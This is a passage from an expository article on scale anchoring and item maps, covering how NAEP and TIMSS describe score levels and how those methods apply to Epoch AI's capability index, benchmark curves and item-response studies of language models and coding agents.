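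In return, the surveys make use of nearly all their items. They also admit multiple-choice items that "almost anchor", with a success rate between 60% and 65%. Khorramdel and colleagues give these counts for TIMSS 2023:

| Where items anchor | Mathematics, grade 4 | Science, grade 4 | Mathematics, grade 8 | Science, grade 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 18 | 10 | 23 |
| Intermediate | 37 | 48 | 35 | 47 |
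| High | 65 | 59 | 75 | 65 |
| Advanced | 62 | 40 | 70 | 58 |
| Nowhere (too difficult) | 8 | 20 | 17 | 37 |
| All items | 192 | 185 | 207 | 230 |

The descriptions of the lowest scores have the least evidence behind them. Only ten items support the description of what an eighth-grader who scores 400 in mathematics can do, compared with 75 for a score of 550.

Some TIMSS items appear in successive rounds, so analysts can check whether they anchor at the same benchmark each time. Between 2019 and 2023, 81% of repeated items did so in each fourth-grade subject, 78% in eighth-grade mathematics and 76% in eighth-grade science. For the paper version of PIRLS, the figure between 2016 and 2021 was 83%. Some disagreement is unavoidable because small changes in an item's estimated curve can move it across a threshold. But since about one item in five was labeled differently the second time, a summary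 of many items is more trustworthy than the placement of any one. The experts also start from the previous round's text, so similar descriptions across rounds are not independent evidence that students' skills at each benchmark have stayed the same.

NAEP's long-term trend series, a separate assessment that tracks results since the early 1970s, has older descriptions. NCES divides each scale in the series into five levels, which analysts described by anchoring the 1984 reading and 1986 mathematics results. NAEP's *Performance Levels* gives the required success rates as 80% in reading and 75% in mathematics, but Kolstad gives the 1986 mathematics criterion as 65%. NCES's *Interpreting NAEP Long-Term Trend Results*, a guide to the 2025 assessments, still includes performance levels alongside scale scores. The old descriptions are accurate only if students with a given score still have the skills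 that students with that score had in the 1980s.

### What students can do and what they should be able to do

An anchor description reports what students at a given score can do, whereas NAEP's achievement levels (Basic, Proficient and Advanced) began as statements of what students *should* be able to do. Experts write these statements from the curriculum framework, and judges then choose a cut score to match each one. Students who reach the cut score may still be unable to do what the description lists, because the judges may have set the score too low or the experts may have misjudged which skills are hard.

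Scale anchoring can be used to check the official descriptions of score levels. Analysts anchor the test's items at the existing levels, a panel describes what students at each level can do, and the panel compares its description with the official one. Loomis likens this to translating a text back into its original language. NAEP has also used anchoring to write the official descriptions. For the 1996 science assessment, the Governing Board rejected its contractor's recommended cut scores and set its own. It then had two small panels per grade describe what students at the new levels could do, and adopted one group's text.

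For several years NAEP's reports carried both kinds of description. Koretz and Deibert (1993), in *Interpretations of National Assessment of Education Progress (NAEP) Anchor Points*, reviewed a large number of newspaper and magazine articles. Journalists used the descriptions widely but seldom mentioned that the achievement levels were a matter of judgement. Many who printed a test item also confused the share of students reaching a level with the share answering the item correctly. The share answering correctly was usually much higher.

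### Testing the official descriptions against students' answers

The most critical evidence comes from *Mapping Test Items to the 1992 NAEP Mathematics Achievement Level Descriptions*, a study by the research centre CRESST (Sugrue, Novak and colleagues, 1995). The study split the official level descriptions into 84 statements, such as "estimating with whole numbers". For each of the three grades, six mathematics educators went through roughly 200 items and marked every statement that applied to each item. They did not know that the statements belonged to different levels.

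The judges often disagreed. At fourth grade, all six chose the same statement for only about a quarter of the items, so the researchers accepted a match when four judges agreed. Even then, one statement about using problem-solving strategies matched 70 items and split the judges three to three on another 62. One judge wrote that distinguishing a "simple" real-world problem from a "routine" one "drove me wild". The judges were generally more consistent about statements that named mathematical content than about those that named a mental process.

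The researchers then checked the statements against students' answers, using a version of the anchoring rules. A statement fitted its level if at least 65% of students at that level succeeded on the median item matched to it and fewer than half did at the level below. Of the 39 statements with at least nine matched items, 17 fitted their level.

| Statement | Official level | Items | Below Basic | Basic | Proficient | Advanced |
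|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental algebraic concepts in problem solving | Basic | 15 | 20% | 37% | 74% | 96% |
| Properties of informal geometry | Proficient | 49 | 23% | 48% | 69% | 90% |
| Reasoning skills beyond arithmetic | Proficient | 9 | 0% | 4% | 16% | 44% |
| Number sense to judge whether an answer is reasonable | Advanced | 50 | 46% | 72% | 90% | 96% |

The geometry statement fits, but students at the Basic level did almost twice as well on a skill listed only for Advanced students as on the algebra listed for their own level. Sugrue and colleagues concluded that the descriptions did not validly characterise what students at each level could do.

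Part of the misfit comes from vague wording. The number-sense statement could apply to almost any calculation, and the judges split evenly on another 45 items. The researchers also assigned each item to the highest level from which any statement matched it, so this one statement put 50 of the 75 items into the eighth-grade Advanced set. That explains much of why students seemed to find Advanced items so easy. The misfit still counts against the descriptions, because the public would have to interpret the same wording without six experts to help.

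The study tested statements of what students should be able to do, which experts had written before seeing the results. It strongly supports checking such statements against performance, but it is a weaker argument against scale anchoring because scale anchoring begins with performance. Its finding about vague language still applies to scale anchoring, since anchoring panels use much the same vocabulary.

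The testing company ACT reached the opposite conclusion about the 1992 reading levels. One of its panels received items already sorted by whether students at each level could do them, and compared them with the official descriptions. Another panel sorted the items using only the descriptions. ACT judged that the two classifications agreed closely and called the evidence compelling. But ACT counted students as able to do an item at a success rate of 50%, a more lenient standard than CRESST's, and it had helped set the levels it was evaluating.

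### Comparing panels and item pools

If anchor descriptions reflect the test rather than the people writing them, two panels should produce similar ones. ETS tested this with NAEP geography. In 2000, a panel of people who had helped develop the test described the items from the 1994 assessment. In 2002, the same panel and a new one worked independently on the eighth-grade items from 2001. The new panel's members knew geography but had no experience with NAEP, and they did not see the framework or the official descriptions until they had finished.

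ETS staff judged the two panels' descriptions to be very similar in content, although they called some differences substantive. The newcomers wrote longer and more detailed descriptions. Because the newcomers could not have copied the official wording, their agreement with the experienced panel is the best evidence that anchoring is reproducible. The evidence would be stronger if ETS staff had measured the agreement instead of comparing the texts by eye, which they acknowledged was subjective. They recommended using two panels whenever possible, but the later studies that Loomis reviews used one panel per grade.

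The 2003 mathematics study tested whether descriptions depend on the particular items in the test. NAEP releases and replaces some items after each assessment, so the pool had changed considerably since 1992. Two panels, one for fourth grade and one for eighth, each described the 1992 items and then, eight months later, the 2003 items. ETS staff found "strong similarities" between the two sets of descriptions at fourth grade and "considerable similarity" at eighth. The main exception was eighth-grade geometry. Students at the Basic and Proficient levels could solve quite different kinds of problem in the two years, though the problems at each level were about equally demanding.

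Using the same panel for both pools removed differences between panels, but it also allowed members to repeat their earlier descriptions. The geometry result suggests that they did not simply do so. It also shows that the level of demand at a score can stay the same while the topics change, so the general character of a description is more reliable than its list of topics.

Panels have also found clear mismatches. In 2009, NAEP introduced a new reading framework but kept the 1992 cut scores. Panellists compared descriptions of students' actual performance with the official 1992 descriptions, and rated the match as weak in 25% of cases, moderate in 73% and strong in 2%. They then drafted new descriptions, which the Governing Board adopted.

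### When anchoring is likely to fail

Anchoring takes a lot of work and relies heavily on judgement, so it helps to know beforehand whether a test is suitable. In *Statistical Procedures to Evaluate Quality of Scale Anchoring*, Haberman, Sinharay and Lee (2011) propose statistical checks and apply them to several data sets from a teacher licensing test. They see little reason to carry out a full study if the checks suggest that anchoring will probably fail. Sinharay, Haberman and Lee (2011) returned to the question in a journal case study, *When Does Scale Anchoring Work?*

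Scale anchoring can fail when too few items meet the selection rules. Fourth-grade science in 2009 came close to this at the bottom of the scale. With a criterion of 67%, only 28 of the 196 items anchored at Basic, while 50 anchored at Proficient, 75 anchored at Advanced, and 32 were too hard to anchor even at Advanced. More than half of the items were therefore at or above the Advanced level. Panellists rated the match between the official Basic description and students' performance as only weak or moderate. After considering this and comparisons with other tests, the Governing Board raised the fourth-grade cut scores for Basic and Proficient and lowered the Advanced cut score in all three grades.

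The criterion also affects how many items remain. In a trial run for the 2009 reading assessment, which used a 50% criterion, 19% of fourth-grade items did not anchor. In the main study, which used 67%, the share rose to 27%. The excluded items may test knowledge that no other item covers, so a description based only on the rest can be incomplete without readers being able to tell. Loomis recommends that panels discuss the excluded items too.

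Scale anchoring can also fail when a test has plenty of anchor items, because the items that statistically separate one score point from the one below may have too little in common to describe briefly. Suppose that fractions, graphs and geometry all appear at 250, 300 and 350, and the difficulty depends on awkward numbers or tempting wrong answers. The panel could then write only that students at 300 can solve "some" or "more complex" problems of each kind.

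### Forsyth's objection

Robert Forsyth criticised the method itself in 1991, using the descriptions of NAEP's 1986 mathematics scale. According to Sugrue and colleagues, he considered them too ill-defined to support valid interpretations. Suppose six items anchor at 300, two of them on area, and the panel writes that students at 300 can solve problems involving area. This sounds like a claim about all such problems, from the floor of a room to irregular shapes, but the evidence is only two questions. Sugrue and colleagues endorse a standard similar to Forsyth's from the measurement specialist Anthony Nitko, under which a domain is well defined only if it is clear which tasks belong to it. Unlike Popham's list of 250 spelling words, "problems involving area" does not meet that standard.

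Mark Reckase answered the same kind of criticism by proposing a more careful reading of the descriptions. In his reading, a description defines a domain of items that vary widely in difficulty. Saying that students at a level can do such problems means they would answer a high proportion of a random sample from that domain correctly, not that they would probably get the hardest one right. He also suggested testing this by writing many items for one skill and seeing how students at that level do on them.

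This reply gives the description a clear meaning but also makes it easier to refute. Sugrue and colleagues designed their study as a version of Reckase's test with existing items, and more than half of the statements failed. For the algebra statement, Basic-level students scored below 65% on over three-quarters of the matched items.

Anchor items are not the random sample that Reckase's reading needs, because analysts select them precisely because students at the anchor point succeed on them. If ten area problems are spread evenly over the scale, the two that anchor at 300 will show a success rate above 65% at 300 however those students do on the other eight. A claim about area problems in general has to account for those that anchor higher, and a panel looking only at the items for 300 does not see them.

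Kolstad thinks experts treat the items in an assessment as one input and balance them against the general content in the framework. The 2003 mathematics study gives this view some support, since descriptions from two different item pools largely agreed. That agreement addresses the worry that a description reflects only a few items that happened to be in the pool, but it doesn't show whether students at a given score can do most problems of the kind described. Testing that requires problems chosen for the purpose.

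### NAEP since the 2017 evaluation

By law, NAEP's achievement levels remain on a trial basis until the commissioner of education statistics finds them reasonable, reliable, valid and informative to the public. In 2017 the National Academies, the parent body of the National Research Council, published an evaluation meant to inform that decision. The National Assessment Governing Board's *Developing a Comprehensive Plan to Implement the Governing Board’s Response* (2019) reproduces the evaluation's main recommendations. The evaluation recommended that NAEP check that the frameworks, items, descriptions and cut scores in mathematics and reading agree with each other, and revise the descriptions where they don't match students' performance. It also recommended removing the trial label once NAEP had shown satisfactory agreement.

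The National Assessment Governing Board changed its policy in response. Under its *Achievement Levels Work Plan*, experts use the results of each assessment to write a new kind of description, which reports what students at each level do know and can do. The statements of what students should be able to do are still used to set standards. In 2018, the board consulted measurement experts on how to do the review. Loomis advised using a 67% criterion, three to five panellists per grade and, if the budget allowed, a second panel to repeat the work.

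In September 2020 the National Assessment Governing Board hired the testing company Pearson to review the descriptions for reading and mathematics in all three grades. Its *NAEP Achievement Level Descriptor Review Study Executive Summary* (2022) states that Pearson used the 2019 assessments. The board intended to keep the cut scores fixed and have experts write descriptions to fit them, reversing the 1992 procedure, in which judges chose scores to fit the descriptions. This makes the descriptions more accurate, but "Proficient" depends less on an independent idea of what students should achieve.

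Such reviews have to continue as the items change, but NAEP may now have less support for them. In its *Joint Comment on 2026 National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP)*, the advocacy group EdTrust cites reports that the government has cancelled the contract for the NAEP Validity Studies Panel, which examines whether the assessment's results remain valid.

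## Item maps for AI capability indices

An item map requires a scale and a curve for each item. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has both, but its items are whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Epoch AI's chart of expected scores, with one curve per benchmark, therefore works as an item map, and testing agencies' rules for placing and selecting items also apply to it. However, some of the usual interpretations of an item map fail because benchmarks differ from questions.

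### How Epoch AI fits the curves

Epoch AI estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope from benchmark scores alone, without assuming anything about how capability depends on release date, developer or training compute. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models in the current fit. Few models have scores on every benchmark, so the method uses models with scores on more than one to link the benchmarks. If several models score about 80% on one benchmark and 30% on another, the second is harder, and models scored on only one of the two can be placed on the same scale.

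Before fitting the curves, Epoch AI rescales scores on multiple-choice benchmarks so that random guessing earns zero. This has the same effect as NAEP's higher criterion for multiple-choice items. Epoch AI also stretches the scores of benchmarks with known errors so that the highest achievable score becomes 100%. In the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 were faulty, so a raw score of 25% on those tiers now counts as 25/0.57, or 44%.

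When a model has several scores on a benchmark, for example from different amounts of thinking, Epoch AI keeps the highest. The curves therefore describe models at their best settings, and someone who runs a model at a cheaper setting should expect lower scores. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an independent version of the index on the forum LessWrong, instead treats each setting as a separate test-taker.

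### ARC-AGI and WeirdML on the map

In Epoch AI's current documentation, the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI and the machine-learning tasks of *WeirdML* share a difficulty of 145.4, with slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. For each WeirdML task, a language model has to work out the properties of an unusual dataset and then design and train a suitable system. Since Epoch AI has already removed the effect of guessing, a benchmark's location at criterion p is

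θ = b + (1/a) ln(p / (1 − p))

| Criterion | ln(p / (1 − p)) | ARC-AGI | WeirdML |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP20 | −1.39 | 138.8 | 128.1 |
| RP50 | 0 | 145.4 | 145.4 |
| RP65 | 0.62 | 148.3 | 153.1 |
| RP80 | 1.39 | 152.0 | 162.7 |

The two benchmarks are at the same point on the scale at RP50, but WeirdML is about 5 points higher at RP65 and almost 11 points higher at RP80. WeirdML would therefore look much harder than the other benchmark on a map drawn at RP80, and much easier on one drawn at RP20.

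These locations are calculated from slopes that Epoch AI rounds to two decimals. The rounding has little effect on ARC-AGI's location, but WeirdML's slope could be anywhere from 0.075 to 0.085, so its RP80 location could be anywhere from 161.7 to 163.9. At an ECI of 140, Epoch AI's table gives an expected ARC-AGI score of 25%, while the rounded slope gives 24%.

Kolstad objected to high criteria because they move items with flat curves the most, even though success on those items depends less on the ability the scale measures. A benchmark's curve may instead be flat because its tasks vary widely in difficulty, which is how Ho and colleagues interpret the slope. A benchmark with easy, medium and very hard tasks has a flat curve even if each task sharply separates strong models from weak ones. WeirdML's high location at RP80 may therefore mean only that some of its tasks are much harder than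 others.

Epoch AI's chart shows the whole curve, so it does not require choosing a criterion. The National Research Council similarly recommended, for adult literacy, showing the chance of success on a task at every level. But Epoch's chart lacks the other half of an item map, a short description of what each item requires.

The curves also change whenever Epoch AI refits its statistical model. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes a version with 41 benchmarks, 18 fewer than the current one. In the data behind a 2025 version of the chart, OpenAI's o3 had an ECI of 144.3 at its high setting, but in September 2026 Epoch AI gave it 147.1. On the current ARC-AGI curve, the older value would imply an expected score of 44% and the newer one 59%. Only the newer value should be used with that curve, because a new fit can change the benchmarks' difficulties as well as the AI models' capabilities. An item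 map for the ECI should therefore give the date of its fit, so that readers can take a model's score and a benchmark's curve from the same fit.

### Selecting benchmarks that typify a score

NAEP's 1992 selection rules can show which benchmarks would help describe an ECI of 150 if the next lower anchor point were 140. Three of the rules apply unchanged. The fourth required an item to lie within 12.5 points of its anchor point, which was a quarter of the 50-point spacing between anchor points. With a spacing of 10 points, the equivalent limit is 2.5 points.

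| Rule | ARC-AGI | WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at 150 is at least 65% | 72% | 59% (fails) |
| Expected score at 140 is at most 50% | 25% | 39% |
| The gap is at least 30 percentage points | 47 | 20 (fails) |
| The RP65 location is within 2.5 points of 150 | 148.3 | 153.1 (fails) |

ARC-AGI meets all four conditions and anchors at 150. WeirdML fails three of them, and its curve is too flat to anchor anywhere when anchor points are 10 points apart. Its expected score rises fastest around its difficulty, but even the 10-point step centred there raises it only from 40% to 60%, less than the required gain of 30 percentage points.

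With a slope of 0.08, WeirdML can anchor only if the anchor points are at least 1.24/0.08, or about 15.5 points, apart. At that minimum spacing, they would have to be near 137.7 and 153.1. Wider spacing allows more choices of anchor points, but WeirdML can still fail to anchor. With anchor points at 135 and 155, it rises from 30% to 68% and anchors at 155. With anchor points at 140 and 160, it rises from 39% to 76%, but its RP65 location is about 7 points below 160, outside a 5-point band. ARC-AGI needs a spacing of only 6 points. These figures also depend on the rounded slopes.

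Anchoring in steps of 10 ECI points thus selects benchmarks whose own tasks are all about equally difficult. Readers may not care most about those benchmarks, and one with a wide range of realistic tasks could be excluded. There are also few benchmarks to choose from. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, models range from about 85 to 150. If the current 59 benchmarks were spread evenly over that range, each 10-point step would have only about nine before any selection. In TIMSS, even the description with the fewest items had ten after selection.

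A panel with so few items would be tempted to overgeneralise. From ARC-AGI alone, it could justifiably write that models at 150 solve most puzzles of this kind. Writing that they "can reason about abstract patterns" would go far beyond the evidence, as in Forsyth's example of problems involving area.

### An expected score is not a chance of success

For a benchmark, unlike a single question, 65% on the curve is an average over many tasks, so the model's chance of succeeding at any particular task may be far from 65%.

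Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks have a difficulty of 135.4 and the other half 155.4, and every task has a slope of 0.21, the same as ARC-AGI as a whole. Between 140 and 150, this hypothetical benchmark behaves almost exactly like WeirdML.

| ECI | Each easier task | Each harder task | Benchmark average | WeirdML's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 72% | 4% | 38% | 39% |
| 150 | 96% | 24% | 60% | 59% |

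A model at 150 should score 60% on this benchmark, but it doesn't have a 60% chance of completing any particular task. It nearly always completes the easier tasks and usually fails the harder ones, so the average would badly mislead someone who wants to give it a task like the harder ones.

The invented benchmark also fails to anchor at 150, because its average there is below 65% and only 22 percentage points higher than at 140. Under the NAEP rules, however, its easier tasks anchor at 140 and its harder ones at 160. A model's chance of success on each easier task rises from 24% at 130 to 72% at 140, and its chance on each harder task rises from 24% at 150 to 72% at 160. An analyst who had only benchmark averages would discard the whole benchmark, but with results for each task could write descriptions for both scores.

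The averages also don't show which tasks a model passes. Two models that each score 60% could succeed on different tasks, because AI abilities are uneven. Some benchmarks measure something other than the share of tasks passed. Ho and colleagues list the metric for BALROG, a collection of games, as average progress, and the metric for a story-writing benchmark as a mean score on a rubric. A score of 65% on such a benchmark may mean that the model got most of the way through every game, or wrote stories that were all fairly good.

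Ho and colleagues used averages because results for individual questions are not available for many benchmarks, and they wanted a wide range of tasks and difficulties. They acknowledge that if someone split a benchmark at random into two halves and entered them separately, the original questions would have twice the weight in the index, although no data had changed. What counts as one item on the map therefore depends partly on how the benchmark's makers happened to group their questions.

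### How far single models stray from the curve

A curve predicts the average score of models with a given ECI, and a particular model can score well above or below it. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, three models with an ECI of about 138.6 had very different scores on the OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 40% at its basic setting, o3-mini scored 64% at medium effort, and an April 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 73%. Epoch AI warned that the shaded 90% band around each curve in the chart covered only the uncertainty about the expected score, so individual models can fall outside it.

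Epoch AI's current method includes an estimate of this scatter. For a benchmark whose scores have a standard deviation of σ where the expected score is 50%, the standard deviation at an expected score of μ is

s = 2σ√(μ(1 − μ))

Epoch AI starts by assuming that σ is typically around 0.1, then adjusts the value for each benchmark. At 0.1, the score of a model expected to get 72% has a standard deviation of 2 × 0.1 × √(0.72 × 0.28), or about 9 percentage points. Roughly one in three such models would miss its expected score by more than that.

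The ECI estimates themselves are also uncertain. Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate for o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, is 142.7, with a 90% interval from 140.9 to 143.7. That interval is less than 3 points wide, but the ARC-AGI curve is so steep there that it covers expected scores from 28% to 41%.

How well a curve predicts scores varies by benchmark. When Epoch AI compared scores on each benchmark with the ECI, the median correlation was 0.90, but the values ranged from 0.46 to 0.96. Every benchmark is an input to the index, so strong correlations were to be expected, and the chart is not an independent check on what the ECI means. The curve is mainly useful for benchmarks that nobody has run on a model, because an actual score is better evidence. Even then, it is a poor guide for a benchmark with a correlation near 0.46.

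The chart can also be used to estimate an ECI from a benchmark score, and these estimates are most precise in the middle of a curve. The LessWrong essay *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates that a score of 50% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest set of problems, implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176 ± 4. The essay calculates these errors by dividing the scatter in the scores by the steepness of the curve, aP(1 − P), where P is the score. As P rises from 50% to 95%, P(1 − P) falls from 0.25 to 0.0475, so the error grows about fivefold.

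The fivefold growth depends on the assumption that scores scatter equally at every point on the curve. According to the essay, this assumption is not very accurate near the ends, where scores scatter less. With Epoch AI's formula for s, the error would grow from 0.75 to about 1.7. Either way, a score near the ceiling of a benchmark is less informative about a model's capability than one near the middle.

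### Old benchmarks at the low end, new ones at the top

The low end of the map depends on benchmarks that developers have largely stopped reporting. Epoch AI takes the scores for 14 of its 59 benchmarks from developers' own reports, and 13 of those 14 benchmarks date from 2016 to 2022, including GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. The 2025 data for three mathematics benchmarks show how tests replace one another as models improve. The FrontierMath column gives raw scores on Tiers 1–3 of the first version, and a dash means the data contain no score.

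| Model | ECI in 2025 | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | 116.8 | 70% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 92% | 1% | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 126.1 | 91% | 7% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130.0 | – | 7% | 1% |
| o1-mini (high) | 136.8 | – | 47% | 1% |
| o4-mini (high) | 143.5 | – | 82% | 17% |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 150.0 | – | 87% | 25% |

In these data, no model with an ECI above about 126 or released after September 2024 has a GSM8K score. The test is saturated, so developers have little reason to run it on newer models. Epoch AI would have little to gain from running it either, because a model needs at least four adjusted scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index, and near-perfect results do not count towards that minimum.

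A reader can still infer from the GSM8K curve that a model at 150 should get nearly everything right. This extrapolation from weaker models is probably safe, since a model that solves most competition problems should manage simpler word problems, but it does not show how often a strong model makes a careless mistake. A business that plans to run a million simple calculations would need to know whether the failure rate is 1% or 0.01%, and it cannot learn that from the chart.

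Weak models do have scores on the old benchmarks, but the scores vary widely even among models with similar ECIs. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small coding model from September 2024, and the older Falcon-40B both had an ECI of about 104, but they scored 66% and 25% respectively on GSM8K. Developers can choose which results to publish and can optimise their models for popular tests. Epoch AI counters selective reporting with its own evaluations and independent leaderboards, but it acknowledges that optimisation for benchmarks can inflate a model's estimated capability. Data on smaller models are also spottier because Epoch AI gives priority to frontier models, as a staff member explains in its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The index leaves out models released before 2023 because there are too few results for them.

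The two ends of the scale are linked only through models tested on both old and new benchmarks. In the 2025 data, just five models have scores on both GSM8K and the OTIS Mock AIME. They scored between 82% and 92% on the first and between 1% and 7% on the second, so nearly all of these results come from the flat parts of the curves, where scores change little with capability. Other benchmarks of intermediate difficulty strengthen the link. But the distance between a model at 100 and one at 150 depends on a chain of such links, and few if any tests measure both models well.

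The newest benchmarks, at the top of the map, are often so hard that most models score close to zero. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks, because most of the data come from the flat lower part of the curve. As better models score in the middle of the curve, the estimates should improve, and some benchmarks may move down the map. Until then, a statement such as "models will reach 65% on this benchmark at an ECI of 170" is a forecast about models that do not exist yet, whereas NAEP's item maps summarise the results of students who have already taken the test.

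### Scores for mathematics, software and cybersecurity

A single ECI hides differences between fields, so Epoch AI also calculates separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. According to *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch AI calculates the mathematics and software scores by keeping each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimating each model's capability using only its scores on benchmarks in that field. A model needs results on at least two of those benchmarks.

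Epoch AI gives the example of a model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics score of 160, meaning that it performs on mathematics benchmarks as a model with a general ECI of 160 would be expected to. On an item map, the model's predicted scores on mathematics benchmarks are therefore the values of their curves at 160. For a mathematics benchmark with a difficulty of 155 and a slope of 0.21, the prediction is 74% at 160, compared with 50% at the general ECI of 155.

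The cyber score is calculated differently because the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. Epoch AI adds 34 of them, refits the whole statistical model with an older method, and then estimates capability from the cyber results. Some AI models, including an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, have a cyber score but no general ECI. The cyber score may lag behind updates to the general index because it comes from a separate fit, and a small gap between the two scores is weaker evidence of specialisation than it looks.

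Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude score higher in software than on the general ECI, and lower in mathematics. For Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the mathematics score is within one point of the general ECI. A lower mathematics score means that Claude does worse on mathematics benchmarks than other models with the same general ECI usually do. It does not mean that Claude is worse at mathematics than at programming in absolute terms, or that a person would find its mathematics weak.

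The scores also can't show which field is advancing faster. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 in each field, as in the general index. If AI had improved far more in mathematics than in software between those two models, both scores would still have risen by 20 points. Because GPT-5 is fixed at 150 in every field, its strengths and weaknesses don't appear in its own scores, but they shift the scores of other models. To compare progress in the two fields, a reader has to check the benchmarks to see which tasks models could do before and which they can do now.

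## Describing AI systems by the individual tasks they pass

Epoch AI's curves describe whole benchmarks, so they can't show which tasks a model scoring 150 completes. To anchor an AI scale the way NAEP does, analysts would need a curve for every task. Several research groups have fitted such curves to language models, with fairly good results. It is harder to justify the step from "models at this score usually pass this task" to "this model can do it".

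### What an anchoring study would need

The study would start from a table showing whether each model passed or failed each task. Analysts could take each model's ECI as given and estimate every task's difficulty and slope from which models passed it and which failed. Land and Bikel (2026) used a similar method in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, first estimating the abilities of 114 models, then holding these fixed while fitting a separate curve to each of 19,164 questions. Analysts would then apply selection rules such as NAEP's and give the qualifying tasks to a panel.

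Each model would have to attempt each task several times. A student answers a NAEP item once, so a success rate of 65% describes a group of students. For AI models, 65% could mean that every model succeeds in about two attempts out of three, or that about two-thirds of the models always succeed and the rest never do. The figure describes an individual model only in the first case, and one run per model isn't enough to distinguish the two cases. With ten runs, the standard error of a 65% success rate is √(0.65 × 0.35/10), or about 15 percentage points, and with a hundred runs it is about 5.

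Whether an agent passes a task also depends on how analysts combine its runs. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents, each a language model combined with a harness, the software that gives the model tools and instructions and through which it acts. Agents had multiple attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks in a computer terminal, and the researchers counted a task as passed if at least half the attempts succeeded. This rule changes the criterion, because an agent with a 65% chance of success on each of five attempts would pass 76% of the time. The paper's conclusions held when the researchers counted every attempt separately, but an item map would have to state which rule was used.

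Repeated runs are expensive. Ge and colleagues cite an average cost of $350 to $500 for running one agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software-repair tasks. Running 50 agents ten times each would therefore cost $175,000 to $250,000.

The panel would need more than the statement of each task, because experts who saw only that would probably miss some of what makes a task hard. Ge and colleagues had language models rate coding tasks on features such as the complexity of the required fix, and used the ratings to predict which agents would succeed. They measured accuracy as the chance that a successful run receives a higher predicted probability of success than a failed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On SWE-bench Verified, predictions using ratings of the task statement alone reached 0.786. Adding the tests, the reference solution and information about the surrounding code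 raised this to 0.845.

### How well the curves predict new results

One of the largest studies, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), covers 192 models and 5,255 items from eight benchmarks of harmful compliance, over-refusal and truthfulness. Three fixed tests of 25 items each recovered the three abilities the analysis had identified. About ten items, chosen to suit the model, were enough to recover its score on several of the benchmarks. Short tests like these can score a new model only after someone has fitted the curves by running many models on every item.

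*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) uses AI models left out of the fit to test short versions of MGSM, a set of mathematics problems in eleven languages, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. With the one-parameter model, which gives all items the same slope, the error was essentially the same for the new AI models as for the original ones. The two- and three-parameter models fit the original answers more closely, but their short versions of MMLU had a large positive bias for both the original and the new AI models. A subset chosen with a better-fitting model can therefore misrepresent the whole benchmark, which is also a risk with anchor items, although this result does not show that the estimated slopes were wrong.

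Ge and colleagues report the most detailed predictions for single tasks. The table uses the measure described above. For new tasks and new benchmarks, the predictions combine the ratings with a numerical summary of each task's text. The last column gives the result when the fit includes the outcomes it has to predict, which is a practical upper limit.

| What was new | Benchmark | Simple baseline | Prediction | Ceiling |
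|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| Tasks | SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| Tasks | GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |
| Agents | SWE-bench Verified | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.949 |
| Agents | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| Whole benchmark | SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.674 | 0.913 |
| Whole benchmark | GSO | 0.637 | 0.719 | 0.912 |

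Anchoring would not require predictions for tasks that no agent has tried. The test closest to this use hid individual results but kept other results for the same agent and the same task. Its accuracy in predicting the hidden results on SWE-bench Verified was 0.939, so one ability value per agent and one difficulty value per task explain much of which agents pass which tasks.

But this measure only checks whether the predictions rank outcomes correctly. Squaring every predicted probability would turn 81% into 66% without changing the measure. A selection rule with a 65% threshold needs accurate probabilities, so an anchoring study should also check that agents with a predicted 65% chance of passing do pass about 65% of the time. Ge and colleagues also used the same slope for every task, so their curves can place tasks on the scale but cannot identify those on which success rises too slowly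 to typify a score.

### Ability and average accuracy

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that average accuracy and IRT ability are different notions of capability, and that evaluators often use one without saying so. An average counts every item equally. IRT estimates an underlying ability from which items a model gets right, so two models with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates.

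Suppose four tasks all have a difficulty of 150, two with a slope of 0.05 and two with a slope of 0.20. Model A passes only the two with flat curves, and model B passes only the two with steep curves, so each scores 50%. In the two-parameter model, the best-fitting ability solves

Σ aᵢ(xᵢ − Pᵢ) = 0

where xᵢ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Each task counts in proportion to its slope, and the solution is about 141 for model A and 159 for model B. Under the one-parameter model both would get 150. Four tasks are far too few for a real estimate, but the same weighting applies to longer tests.

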